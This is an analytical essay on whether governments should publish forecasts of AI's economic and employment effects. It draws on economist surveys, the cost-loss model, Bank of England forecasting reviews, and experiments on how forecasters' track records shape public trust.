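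Each person first estimated the probability of three scenarios for how capable AI would be by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%.

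All five groups expected the economy to grow by about 2.5% a year up to 2030. Government and private forecasts are typically 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term. Of the nine medium-term forecasts in the comparison, only the White House budget office's, at 2.8%, was higher than the economists'. But 2.5% is barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years, so the economists are mostly predicting that growth won't slow down.

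The survey also asked about 2050, both overall and on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 is rapid.

| Economists' median forecast | Recent level | 2050, overall | 2050, after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

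The fall to 55% would return the share of adults in the labour force to its level before most women had paid jobs. An ageing population explains some of the fall, and the researchers attribute roughly half of it, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

Growth of 3.5% is surprisingly low for an economy with machines that can do most human work better and as cheaply. The economists' main explanation was that firms take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity and computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and ageing. These are good reasons to expect a delay, but they are less convincing as explanations for low growth in 2050, twenty years after the machines arrive. The researchers suggest that the historical data on the survey screen may also have led people to give answers closer to past values.

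The economists were very unsure. Assuming rapid AI progress, their typical range for economic growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of growth below that range and a 10% chance of growth above it. The AI company staff and policy researchers gave a median of 5.3%, and nobody's median was close to the 30% that some models predict.

Economists' forecasts of which occupations would grow by 2030 were unrelated to the AI exposure ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, which are one of the five sources for the US government's exposure table.

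### Is the disagreement about AI or economics?

Official forecasters would like to know whether they could forecast growth much better if they knew how capable AI would become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance in the economists' forecasts. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes are spread, and it has a useful property:

total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages.

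The researchers used each economist's ranges to estimate a full set of probabilities for growth, then pooled them. They could also separate how unsure each economist was from how much the economists disagreed with each other. For growth up to 2030, the result was:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% |
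| Differences between scenarios | 5.2% |

Disagreement among economists about AI progress accounts for 0.3 points of the last 5.2%. Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth accounts for 16.1%, over fifty times as much. Learning which scenario would happen would barely narrow the forecast, reducing its standard deviation from about 1.49 percentage points to about 1.46.

The method probably understates the role of AI progress a little. The researchers collected ranges only for the rapid scenario and overall, so they had to treat the slow and moderate scenarios as one. A rough calculation from the median forecasts suggests that separating them would raise the share attributed to AI progress from 5% to about 9%, which is still small.

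*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collected 14 published estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth, from 0.07 percentage points to 30. The economist Tom Cunningham argues that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." The lowest estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, who assumed that AI would affect only 4.6% of tasks within ten years. The highest comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI in which AI automates most tasks within two decades, though the model's lead author doesn't expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years. The estimates aren't strictly comparable because they measure different things, including productivity and total output.

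Both findings can be right because they cover different people. A quarter of the surveyed economists put the chance of the rapid scenario at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. But they thought rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so a 13-point gap in probability changes expected growth by about 0.13 points. For someone who believes rapid AI progress would raise growth to 30%, the same gap changes expected growth by more than 3.5 points. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress therefore has a large effect on expected growth only for people who already hold the economic view that advanced AI would transform the economy.

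The scenarios also leave room for interpretation. For "rapid" progress, one economist could picture AI that just meets the description and another could picture something far more capable. Karger and colleagues would then count a disagreement about AI as one about economics. They acknowledge this but think the effect is limited, because the written explanations suggest that most people read the scenarios similarly.

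Cunningham's collection includes some purely economic disagreement too. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same basic formula as Acemoglu but took different input values from the research literature, and their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times his. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel answered similar questions in February 2026. It gave rapid progress a higher probability than respondents to the earlier survey had, but its economic forecasts differed little from theirs.

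### What could be scored by the end of 2028

A government that started forecasting now could check some of its AI forecasts within two years.

| Forecast for 2028 | Could anyone score it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Score on one version of a benchmark | Yes, within days | AI may reach the ceiling early |
| Time horizon on a fixed set of tasks | Yes, within weeks | Estimates become vague near the longest tasks |
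| Share of firms using AI | Yes, from official surveys | A firm counts whether it uses AI a little or a lot |
| Employment in an occupation | Yes, once official data arrive | The total doesn't show AI's effect |
| Share of working hours in which people use generative AI | Roughly | Even the current level is uncertain |
| AI's contribution to growth | No | Nobody can observe growth without AI |
| Whether AI matches humans at nearly all desk work | Only by a vote or a judge | Experts may not agree on what counts |

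An uncertain baseline can make forecasts hard to judge. Murphy and colleagues' expert panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, whereas the economists in the later survey expected 10.1%. The panel had seen a baseline of 2% from an early version of a study, but the later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Forecasters would need to agree on a survey method before they could tell which group was closer.

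Organisers have had to rely on people's opinions to settle the broadest questions. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The expert panel's version depends on whether more than half of its members agree that it does. These questions can be resolved, but forecasters have to predict the judges' opinions as well as the technology. Such questions can also confuse readers. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report on the panel after an error in interpreting one of them.

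The most useful forecast might be of the length of tasks that AI can reliably complete in ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this length has grown much more slowly than METR's chart suggests. At OpenAI, the length of internal tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far less between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart implied. Outsiders can check this only if companies publish the data. Anthropic gave METR access to its internal records but then removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. A government that wanted to score such forecasts would therefore probably need the legal power to demand the figures.

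## Whether a forecast that is often wrong is worth publishing

A critic of official AI forecasts could argue as follows:

1. Official AI forecasts will often be wrong.
2. People make worse decisions with a wrong forecast than with no forecast.
3. Governments should therefore not publish AI forecasts.

Official AI forecasts will often be wrong. Economists miss most recessions, energy agencies underestimated solar power for years, and most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. But forecasts that are often wrong can still improve people's decisions, so frequent errors are not enough reason to withhold them.

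### How false alarms can be worth paying for

Meteorologists use the *cost-loss model* to work out what a forecast is worth. It applies to anyone who must choose between paying to prepare for a bad event and risking a larger loss.

Suppose a state agency has to decide, town by town, whether to retrain office workers before a large local employer replaces them with software. Retraining costs $10 million per town. Job cuts cost a town $50 million if its workers haven't been retrained and nothing if they have. The cuts happen in 15% of towns.

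Without a forecast, the agency has to treat every town alike. If it never retrains anyone, the average loss is 15% of $50 million, or $7.5 million a town. Retraining everywhere costs $10 million a town, so the agency does better by doing nothing.

A forecaster then studies each town. She puts the chance of cuts at 45% in a quarter of the towns and at 5% in the rest, and she is well calibrated. Retraining is worth its cost if the chance of cuts is above 20%, because 20% of $50 million is $10 million. The agency therefore retrains workers only in the towns that she puts at 45%. Over 400 towns, the results (in millions of dollars) are:

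| Policy | Retraining | Losses from cuts | Total | Average per town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 0 | 60 × 50 = 3,000 | 3,000 | 7.5 |
| Always prepare | 400 × 10 = 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 10 |
| Follow the forecast | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 15 × 50 = 750 | 1,750 | 4.375 |
| Know the future | 60 × 10 = 600 | 0 | 600 | 1.5 |

Of the forecaster's 100 warnings, 55 are false alarms, and another 15 towns suffer cuts without a warning. By the simple count that Sergeant Finley used for his tornado forecasts, she is right in 330 of the 400 towns, while somebody who never warned anyone would be right in 340. Her forecast still reduces the agency's average cost by more than 40%, from $7.5 million to $4.375 million.

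The agency would probably get little credit for this. Local newspapers could report on 55 towns where it spent public money preparing for cuts that never came.

The forecast is worth more to some people than to others. If retraining cost $30 million, the agency would need a 60% chance of cuts before it acted, and the forecaster never gives a probability that high. If retraining cost $2 million, the agency would retrain workers everywhere, with or without the forecast. She can only help people whose threshold for acting lies between 5% and 45%. A student, a college and a state agency will all have different thresholds, which is a good reason to publish probabilities instead of an official warning.

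### When following a forecast does harm

A bad enough forecast leaves people worse off. Suppose the forecaster still gives a quarter of the towns a 45% risk of cuts, but picks them no better than chance, so cuts come in only 15% of them. Each warning leads the agency to spend $10 million to avoid an average loss of $7.5 million. The average cost per town rises to $8.125 million, which is more than the agency would lose with no forecast.

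She would have to be quite bad at forecasting for the agency to end up worse off by following her warnings. The agency benefits as long as cuts come after more than 20% of them. She expected cuts after 45%, and even if they came half as often, after 22.5%, the agency would still be slightly better off.

A well-informed forecaster can also do harm. Suppose she judges the towns as well as before but adds 20 percentage points to every answer and publishes 65% and 25%. Both are above the threshold, so the agency retrains workers everywhere and pays $10 million a town, the worst result in the table. But anyone who knew from her record that her figures ran 20 points too high could subtract the excess and bring the average cost back to $4.375 million.

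Most forecasts of AI progress have been too low. If she too understated the risk and never went above 20%, the agency would never prepare, but it wouldn't have prepared without her either, so in this example a low forecast is useless but harmless. It would do damage if the agency had been planning to prepare and decided not to because the official figure was reassuring.

The size of a forecaster's errors doesn't show whether its forecasts are better or worse than the alternatives. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) reports that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite large errors in recent years. Someone who stopped reading them because of those errors might have switched to less accurate forecasts.

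Forecasts can also do harm even if their errors average out to zero. Ruth Curtice, who runs the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, told MPs in March 2026 that governments tend to spend the gain when a forecast improves and don't always cover the loss when it worsens (Treasury Committee, *The OBR*, 2026). Suppose a forecaster raises expected tax receipts by £10 billion in spring and lowers them by £10 billion in autumn. If the government spends all of the gain but covers only half of the loss, it ends up borrowing £5 billion more, although the forecast is back where it started. An AI forecast that moved with each major new model would give ministers many chances to do this. Curtice suggested that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) might respond to news more slowly, which would steady the budget but make the forecasts less up to date.

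The cost-loss example is also too simple, because the agency makes 400 decisions, whereas AI may transform office work only once. If the forecaster is wrong about AI itself, she will be wrong about many towns at once, and the agency could run out of money before her errors average out.

A finance ministry can also lose heavily by expecting either too much or too little growth from AI. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a government that borrows against an AI boom that never arrives and risks a debt crisis, and another that expects modest growth and then faces mass job losses with its old unemployment system. These risks are reasons to hedge, but a minister with no forecast faces them too and knows less about which is more likely.

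### The forecast inside every budget

Governments rarely have the option of acting without a forecast, though the critic compares a wrong forecast with having none. AI Frontiers describes every policy decision as an implicit bet on some economic future. The agency that never retrains anyone acts as though the chance of job cuts were below 20% in every town, even if nobody there has thought about it.

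This argument is a little weaker than it sounds, because the agency's inaction shows only that it puts the chance below 20%. It would make the same decision at 1% as at 19%. A treasury has to be more precise because it needs a specific figure for tax receipts.

It is also an argument for making a forecast, not for publishing one. The Federal Reserve used its staff's forecasts to set interest rates but kept each one secret for about five years. A government could likewise use AI forecasts without publishing them at the time.

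In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), a review written at the Bank's invitation, former Fed chair Ben Bernanke gives several reasons for central banks to publish forecasts. Publishing makes policymakers explain the analysis behind a forecast, why their view has changed and why earlier forecasts missed. Outside analysts can then examine the assumptions and perhaps improve them. Bernanke also treats a forecast as a test of how well policymakers understand the economy, so repeated errors in one direction strongly suggest that they should rethink. If a ministry has never written down its assumption about AI, neither it nor anyone else can notice such a pattern.

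A published forecast is also what economists call a *public good*. One person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to restrict to people who have paid. A company that forecast employment for paralegals would struggle to charge every student who heard the result, so it might sell the forecast privately to a few large law firms or not make one.

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would authorise $3.6 million a year for its employment forecasts, or about two cents per American worker. If the official forecaster were as good as the one in the example, but the decisions were a thousand times smaller, with retraining at $10,000 and losses at $50,000, the forecasts would save an average of $3,125 per decision. About 1,150 decisions a year would then cover the cost. Nobody knows whether the official forecaster would be that good, but the forecasts wouldn't have to help many people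 to pay for themselves.

The public-good argument doesn't show that officials should make the forecasts. Several research groups already publish theirs for free, and a government could pay them to do more. Officials can use confidential tax and payroll records that outsiders can't easily get, but a free official figure might discourage people from thinking for themselves.

A third reason to publish is that rival policies are hard to compare without a common baseline. Suppose Congress is choosing between two ways to help people who lose their jobs to AI. Wage insurance costs $5,000 a worker. A training scheme costs $400 million to set up and then $1,000 a worker. The sponsors of wage insurance assume that 50,000 people will need help and announce a cost of $250 million. The sponsors of the training scheme assume 200,000 and announce $600 million. Wage insurance looks much cheaper, but it would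 cost $1 billion for 200,000 people.

An official figure would make the comparison fair even if it later turned out to be wrong. Bernanke similarly argues that even inaccurate forecasts can make interest-rate policy more coherent and predictable, if the forecasters use consistent methods and the best information they have. But a wrong baseline can favour the wrong policy. Wage insurance is cheaper than the training scheme only for fewer than 100,000 people, so Congress should see the costs of both at a low figure and a high one.

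### Anchoring and false precision

All these benefits depend on people using the forecast sensibly, and often they don't. One problem is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. The political economist Ben Clift told the Treasury Committee that the OBR is very clear about how uncertain its forecasts are, but the media seize on one number and drop the caveats. That number then strongly affects precise policy decisions.

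Forecasters also anchor on their earlier forecasts. Bernanke found that the Bank of England tended to build each forecast by adjusting the previous one, which could make it slower to notice real changes in the economy. Alan Taylor, a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, notes in *Central reservations* (2026) that from February 2025 to February 2026 the Bank kept revising its forecasts of inflation down and of spare capacity in the economy up. He blames this partly on assumptions carried over from one forecast to the next. Lydia Prieg, an economist at the New Economics Foundation, told the Treasury Committee that responsibility for the official forecast also makes the OBR wait for very strong evidence before it changes its models. An official AI forecaster with the same habits would fall behind quickly, because AI can improve a lot in a year.

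But if governments published no forecasts, people would still anchor on someone else's. Taylor warns that if a central bank doesn't give its main view, markets, commentators or other policymakers will fill the gap. AI companies are already filling this gap for AI forecasts. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) points to chief executives who predict that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years. An official range with a public record is probably a better anchor than a prediction from someone who sells AI, although people may also trust the official range too much.

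A related problem is that forecasts can seem more precise than they are. Julian Jessop of the Institute of Economic Affairs, another British think tank, pointed out to the Treasury Committee that a 1% error in either tax revenue or public spending is about £15 billion. That is the whole margin by which the OBR expects the government to meet its main fiscal rule. Prieg said at the same hearing that it makes no sense to aim for margins smaller than the forecast errors.

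This problem comes more from the rule than from the forecast. The OBR puts the chance of meeting the rule at 56%, but the government passes or fails on the central forecast alone, so a 51% chance counts the same as a 90% chance. Congress could make the same mistake with AI. If a law released retraining money whenever the official forecast showed a fall of at least 10% in an occupation's employment, a revision from 9.9% to 10.1% would matter far more than it should. It would be better to increase the money gradually as the predicted fall grew.

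Publishing a range helps only if people look at it. The Bank of England has long published *fan charts*, in which shaded bands around the central forecast widen further into the future. Bernanke recommended dropping them, partly because the public paid them little attention. He suggested describing the risks in words, publishing the Bank's past errors, and explaining what it had done about them. Taylor disagrees about dropping the charts because he worries that it would suggest the Bank is more certain than it is. If Bernanke is right about the public, most people will also ignore the ranges that the PREPARE Act requires, and a sentence such as "our last four forecasts were all too high" might be more useful.

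### Can anyone put a probability on it?

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King make a deeper objection in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). King was governor of the Bank of England from 2003 to 2013. They argue that for many important questions nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone attach meaningful probabilities to them. In their view, people who give a number anyway are covering up ignorance, and would do better to work out what is going on and choose a plan that will hold up if they are surprised.

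This argument is quite convincing for some questions about AI. If somebody put a 30% chance on AI "transforming the economy" by 2040, it would be hard to say what would count as transformation or which past cases the 30% came from. A forecaster is in a much better position when asked how many bookkeepers the United States will employ in two years. She knows how many there are now and how much the number has changed over past two-year periods, and she will soon find out if her ranges are too narrow.

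A decision-maker also doesn't always need an exact probability. The training agency only has to judge whether the chance of job cuts in a town is above or below 20%. If well-informed people can't agree even on that, Kay and King are right about that town and the forecast is worthless there. But if those people agree that the chance is between 30% and 70%, the agency should retrain the workers without waiting to settle the exact figure.

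### Scenarios

If a single forecast is so easy to misuse, a government could publish scenarios instead. The Bank of England has tried this. In 2023, after badly underestimating inflation, it asked Bernanke to review its forecasting. He and his colleagues found that forecasts at six other central banks had worsened about as much, which suggests that hiring better forecasters wouldn't have solved the problem.

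Bernanke recommended that the Bank of England give less emphasis to its central forecast and regularly publish scenarios beside it. Scenarios can help policymakers decide how much to guard against a risk. If the worst danger is that inflation will be higher than expected, they can estimate how much damage it would do and perhaps keep interest rates a little higher than the central forecast alone would justify. An employment ministry could likewise use a scenario in which AI agents suddenly become much more reliable to decide how much to prepare for that possibility.

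Scenarios can also help explain errors. Taylor describes how the Bank reran its August 2021 forecast with the energy prices and other conditions that followed, and found that they accounted for much of its largest inflation error. An official forecaster could likewise rerun an employment forecast with the actual rate of AI adoption.

The Bank said it would accept all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, but it has been slower to give up the old methods. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, October 2025) said the Bank would keep a central projection that most of the rate-setting committee considered a reasonable baseline, though the committee would rely on it less when the economy was unusually uncertain. The Bank would also keep the fan charts "for now",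 basing them on past errors and describing the balance of risks in words.

Six months later, the Bank dropped the central projection for one report and published only its three energy-price scenarios. Taylor reports that the reaction was mostly positive, but in his June speech he points out that the scenarios had no probabilities attached. Each more severe scenario also combined higher energy prices with larger knock-on effects on wages and other prices, so readers couldn't tell how much of the extra inflation came from each. Three levels of each would give nine combinations, and the Bank published only the three in which both were at the same level.

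AI scenarios could easily have the same fault. A government might publish one with slow progress and slow adoption, one with moderate progress and adoption, and one with rapid progress and adoption. None of these would include the view of many economists, who expect very capable AI that firms take decades to use properly.

Taylor also argues that nobody can construct a scenario without a central forecast for it to depart from. In his speech, he showed what the Bank of England's traditional forecast would have looked like in April, and it lay between the two milder scenarios. The central forecast had existed in some form, but the public hadn't seen it. By July, the Bank was again publishing a central projection, alongside a milder scenario and an adverse one.

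The training agency also can't use scenarios without probabilities to determine whether the chance of job cuts is above 20%. The Bank could have added probabilities, as Taylor suggests, but it would then have been publishing a forecast. When scenarios have no probabilities, readers may invent their own, for example by assuming that the middle scenario is the most likely.

Officials can also easily ignore scenarios. Prieg told the Treasury Committee that the OBR's reports on long-term risks are good and get plenty of coverage, but that everyone forgets them on Budget day.

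Even in April, the Bank of England still published a staff projection of inflation for the next six months. Inflation in June was 0.4 percentage points lower than projected. A government could similarly publish AI forecasts for the next two years and scenarios for the period after that, when nobody has much idea of the probabilities.

### Monitoring

Perhaps governments should measure what is happening now instead of forecasting. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark proposed that governments build the capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, arguing that AI was moving too fast for governments to depend on others for information. AI Frontiers recommends watching the indicators on which optimistic and sceptical economists disagree, such as wages in different occupations, adoption in heavily regulated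 industries like healthcare, and patents per dollar of research.

It looks too optimistic to say, as AI Frontiers does, that governments already have the necessary data and only need to pay attention to them. Palagashvili (2026), in *AI and the American Workforce*, reports that estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9% to 78%, depending on the source and the definition. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The reported share rose from 10% to 17%. A forecast of 11% would have been off by one percentage point under the old question and by six under the new one.

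The existing data also miss people who leave their employers to work for themselves. Palagashvili found that the number of self-employed people without staff rose by 20% in the ten occupations most exposed to AI between 2022–23 and 2025, and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. Among management analysts, the share working this way rose from 5.6% to 7.0% by early 2026, while total employment in the occupation kept growing. She does not claim that AI caused these changes. But if a bookkeeper left a firm and kept doing its work on her own, payroll records would show a lost job. Whether an employment forecast turned out to be right could therefore depend on whether the official count included people like her.

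Palagashvili supports the PREPARE Act's plans to ask about AI in three federal surveys and to let AI companies share data voluntarily with statisticians. She would also ask workers which of their tasks had changed, and link firms' answers about AI to records of hiring and pay so that researchers could compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. Official forecasters need these data too, since nobody can score a forecast of AI adoption without a reliable measure of adoption. If a government can afford only forecasts or measurements at first, it should probably start with measurements.

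Monitoring works well when a government can respond faster than the damage spreads. If office jobs in a town disappear in March, legislators can extend unemployment benefits by the summer. But students considering the local bookkeeping course would have needed a warning three years earlier. Decisions that take years to show results therefore still require a forecast of how the measurements will change.

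### Outside forecasters and prediction markets

A government could leave forecasting to outsiders. They don't have to defend an official number, so they can revise their forecasts quickly, and the public can compare dozens of forecasts. Some outsiders have done well on AI, including the METR staff whose informal poll about AI time horizons was consistent with the later result. The prize competition in the PREPARE Act would encourage more people to make forecasts.

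Outside estimates of AI's effect on growth differ so much that a minister who wants to cut taxes can find a respectable economist with a high figure, and an opponent can cite another economist's low one. An average of many forecasts would be harder to abuse, but someone would still have to choose the forecasters. A government that picks the forecasters, sets the questions and agrees to use the average in its budget has more or less created an official forecast.

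In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. Traders who are wrong lose money, which encourages them to be careful. But the price can mislead over long periods. At an interest rate of 4%, a dollar paid in eight years is worth about 73 cents today, so even a trader who was certain of the event wouldn't pay more than 73 cents. A reader could mistake that for a 73% chance. The market's operator can correct this by paying interest on the money people stake. The market also needs enough traders, and few people want to bet on narrow questions such as how many paralegals Ohio will employ in 2034.

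Outsiders will also choose the questions that interest them or their funders. Many forecast when AI will match humans at everything, but far fewer forecast employment in insurance offices. A government that wants forecasts of the second kind will probably have to pay for them.

### Resilience whatever happens

A government could also try to rely less on forecasts. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects on society. They call resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover, the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier paper by two of the three, argues that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a more ordinary technology. Policies that build resilience should do some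 good in either case.

Palagashvili describes one such policy for jobs. In the United States, many people get benefits through their employer and can lose them if they become self-employed. By July 2026, ten states had passed voluntary schemes for benefits that follow workers from job to job. These would help a bookkeeper whether she lost her job to AI, set up her own business because AI made it easier, or left for unrelated reasons.

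In the cost-loss model, if better benefits reduce the loss in an unprepared town from $50 million to $30 million, the average loss without any forecast falls from $7.5 million to $4.5 million. The benefits are therefore worth paying for if they cost less than $3 million a town. They also make the forecaster's advice less useful. Following it now reduces the average cost from $4.5 million to about $3.6 million, which saves $0.9 million instead of $3.1 million. A government with a strong safety net therefore has less to gain from an AI forecast, and a bad forecast would do less harm.

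But resilience costs money even when nothing goes wrong, so the government has to decide how much to buy. At $5 million a town, the same benefits would cost more than they saved if 15% of towns had job cuts, but less than they saved if 30% did. The government therefore still needs to estimate how likely job cuts are. *AI as Normal Technology* itself treats reducing uncertainty as a major goal of policy, alongside resilience.

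Some decisions are also hard to hedge. A government can support people whichever occupations shrink, but a small college can't teach every trade, and a 17-year-old usually has to choose one course.

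## Whether a published record makes people heed a forecast

People usually pay more attention to forecasters with better records, but they give the record less weight than they should, and recent errors influence them much more than old ones. Most of the evidence comes from inflation forecasts and weather warnings, where results arrive quickly. Under the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, the public would wait two years for the first results.

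A forecast's *influence* is how much it changes what people believe or do, which differs from how much they trust the forecaster. Suppose the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) forecasts that a fifth of paralegal jobs will disappear. A student might think BLS is honest and competent but still find this forecast too gloomy. Or she might believe the forecast and take a paralegal course anyway, because it is the only course near her home. We therefore can't learn from a survey about trust alone whether the forecast would change her choice.

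Supporters of public scoring expect good forecasters to gain influence once people can see how often they are right. Opponents expect scoring to draw attention to errors that most people would never have noticed, reducing the influence of even good forecasters.

Either could happen, depending on what people believed before they saw the score. Suppose a reader has her own forecast and wants to combine it with the official one. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the official forecast a weight of

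a² ÷ (a² + b²),

where *a* is the typical size of her own errors and *b* is the typical size of the official forecaster's. If she thinks the official errors are three times as large as hers, she should give the official forecast a weight of 10%. If a published record then shows that they are the same size, the weight should rise to 50%. Scores should therefore help forecasters whom people underrate and hurt those whom people overrate. Even a forecaster whose errors are twice as large as the reader's deserves a weight of 20%, so a poor score is rarely a good reason to ignore a forecast completely.

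### What people do with a track record

McMahon and Rholes (2024), in *Building Central Bank Credibility*, tested how closely people follow this logic. They recruited Americans online, paid them for accurate predictions, and showed them twelve quarters of inflation figures beside a fictional central bank's forecasts. Each participant predicted the next quarter's inflation, saw the bank's forecast, and could then revise the prediction. Someone who moved from 4% to 3% after seeing a forecast of 2% gave the bank a weight of 50%.

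The table shows the bank's average error in each year, in percentage points, and the average weight that people gave its forecast.

| The bank's record | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Weight on its forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent throughout | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 71% |
| Terrible throughout | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 47% |
| Terrible, then excellent | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 64% |
| Poor throughout | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 59% |
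| Excellent, then terrible | 0.13 | 0.65 | 1.71 | 11% |

The top two rows come from an experiment with 528 people, each of whom saw one of five steady records. The terrible bank's errors were 13 times as large as the excellent bank's, but people gave its forecast only a third less weight. The record made practically no difference to that weight when average errors were between 0.36 and 0.83 points. People also gave the bank's forecast about the same weight whether or not they were confident in their own, although the unsure ones had more to gain from it.

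The other three rows come from an experiment in which 516 people each saw all three records. The average error over the three years was the same in each record, but the weight was 64% when the large errors came early and 11% when they came late. The bank that was terrible throughout kept more influence than the bank that was excellent and then got worse. The pattern was the same when the bank's errors were in the opposite direction, and when people forecast average inflation over three years.

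The participants may have been right to ignore the bank, although McMahon and Rholes call this *recency bias*. The researchers made the bank's next forecast roughly as inaccurate as its forecasts over the previous year. Under their payment formula, copying a forecast that was off by 1.7 points would have earned about 31 cents, while people's own first guesses earned 68 cents on average. A forecaster who suddenly gets worse may be using a method that no longer works, which could easily happen when forecasting AI.

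A bank with a bad recent record could recover some influence by explaining itself. In a follow-up with about 700 people, some read a general description of central banking next to the forecast. Others read the same description plus two sentences in which the bank admitted it had underestimated inflation over the past year and said its best guess was that inflation would now fall. The added sentences raised the weight people gave the forecast by about 30 percentage points. Part of that gain may only have offset the effect of the general description, which seems to have made people give the forecast less weight. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the admission from that of the restated forecast, but it does show that admitting the error didn't ruin the bank's influence.

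Some versions of the text added whether the bank had been more or less accurate than other forecasters. McMahon and Rholes conclude that beating its peers helped the bank. The evidence for that looks weak to an outsider, because the gains were 28 and 21 points when the bank had done better than its peers and 23 and 21 when it had done worse. The public may therefore take little interest in the benchmark comparison that the PREPARE Act would require.

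A simpler kind of record is a count of misses. In *Inflation expectations and cognitive uncertainty* (2026), Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich showed 1,036 Americans a real professional's inflation forecast and told them how many times in the past ten years that person had been wrong by more than one percentage point (two, three or six). People then estimated how many times in ten their own revised predictions would be that far out. They rightly became less certain when the professional's record was worse. Each extra miss in the record raised their estimate by about 0.17, so people who saw six misses expected about 0.7 more misses in ten than people who saw two.

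This experiment shows less clearly how much the record changed people's central forecasts. Two of the professionals predicted 2.9% inflation, but one had missed twice and the other six times. After people saw these predictions in the simplest display, their own forecasts averaged 2.6% and 2.7%, respectively. But they had already expected about 2.9%, so neither prediction gave them much reason to change their forecasts.

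### When people underrate the forecaster

These experiments introduced people to forecasters they knew nothing about. Most people already have some opinion of a real institution, and it may be too harsh. *Better than Perceived?* (Bulutay, 2024) surveyed German households about the European Central Bank (ECB) in September 2022, when euro area inflation was above 9%. The ECB's inflation forecasts from 2001 to 2021 had missed by less than one percentage point on average. Only about 13% of respondents guessed this. At least 21% thought the average error was more than three points, which is larger than any single error the ECB made in that period.

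Bulutay randomly divided 4,863 people into groups. One group saw the ECB's forecast of 2.3% inflation for 2024, another also saw its average past error, and a third had to guess that error before seeing it. A control group saw an unrelated statistic. Everyone then gave the lowest and highest inflation rates they thought possible in 2024. The average gap between the two was 6.4 percentage points in the control group, 5.3 with the forecast alone and 4.9 for people who had guessed first. Showing the record without asking for a guess made no clear difference beyond that of the forecast alone. People may have focused on the record only after finding out that their own guess was wrong.

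The effect on trust was much smaller. Learning the record raised trust in the ECB by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the gain had disappeared a month later. But at that point, people who had guessed first were 3.7 percentage points less likely to plan more spending on large items, such as cars and furniture, than people who had seen only the forecast. Bulutay checked several outcomes a month later, so this result could be due to chance. If it is real, the record affected people's spending plans for longer than it affected their trust.

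The record also left out the ECB's worst recent year, 2022, when inflation was 8.4% compared with the 3.2% it had forecast in December 2021. A household that distrusted the ECB in September 2022 might have misjudged its accuracy over the past twenty years while correctly judging the past twelve months. An agency that publishes a long average without its latest errors may win some trust, but it will probably lose it once somebody points out the omission.

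A later experiment by Bulutay tested a less flattering comparison. In September 2023, telling people that the ECB had forecast 6.3% inflation for that year raised their trust by 0.08 standard deviations, probably because many had assumed that the forecast was unrealistically low. When they also learned that inflation had already fallen to 5.3%, a sign that the forecast was likely too high, the gain was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. Their trust was still no lower than that of people who saw neither number.

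### Accuracy or authority

A published record can change a forecaster's influence only if that influence depends on accuracy. Hubert (2015), in *Do Central Bank Forecasts Influence Private Agents?*, found that central banks' inflation forecasts moved private forecasts in Sweden, the United Kingdom, Canada, Switzerland and Japan, but that this influence wasn't linked to how accurate the central banks had been. The reason may be that central banks set interest rates, so investors can infer something about what a bank will do next from its inflation forecast, even if the forecast is mediocre.

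The findings depend somewhat on the method. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Hubert (2011) detected influence in only three of the five countries. Sweden's central bank was the only one that forecast inflation better than the private sector, and its accuracy seemed to add to its influence.

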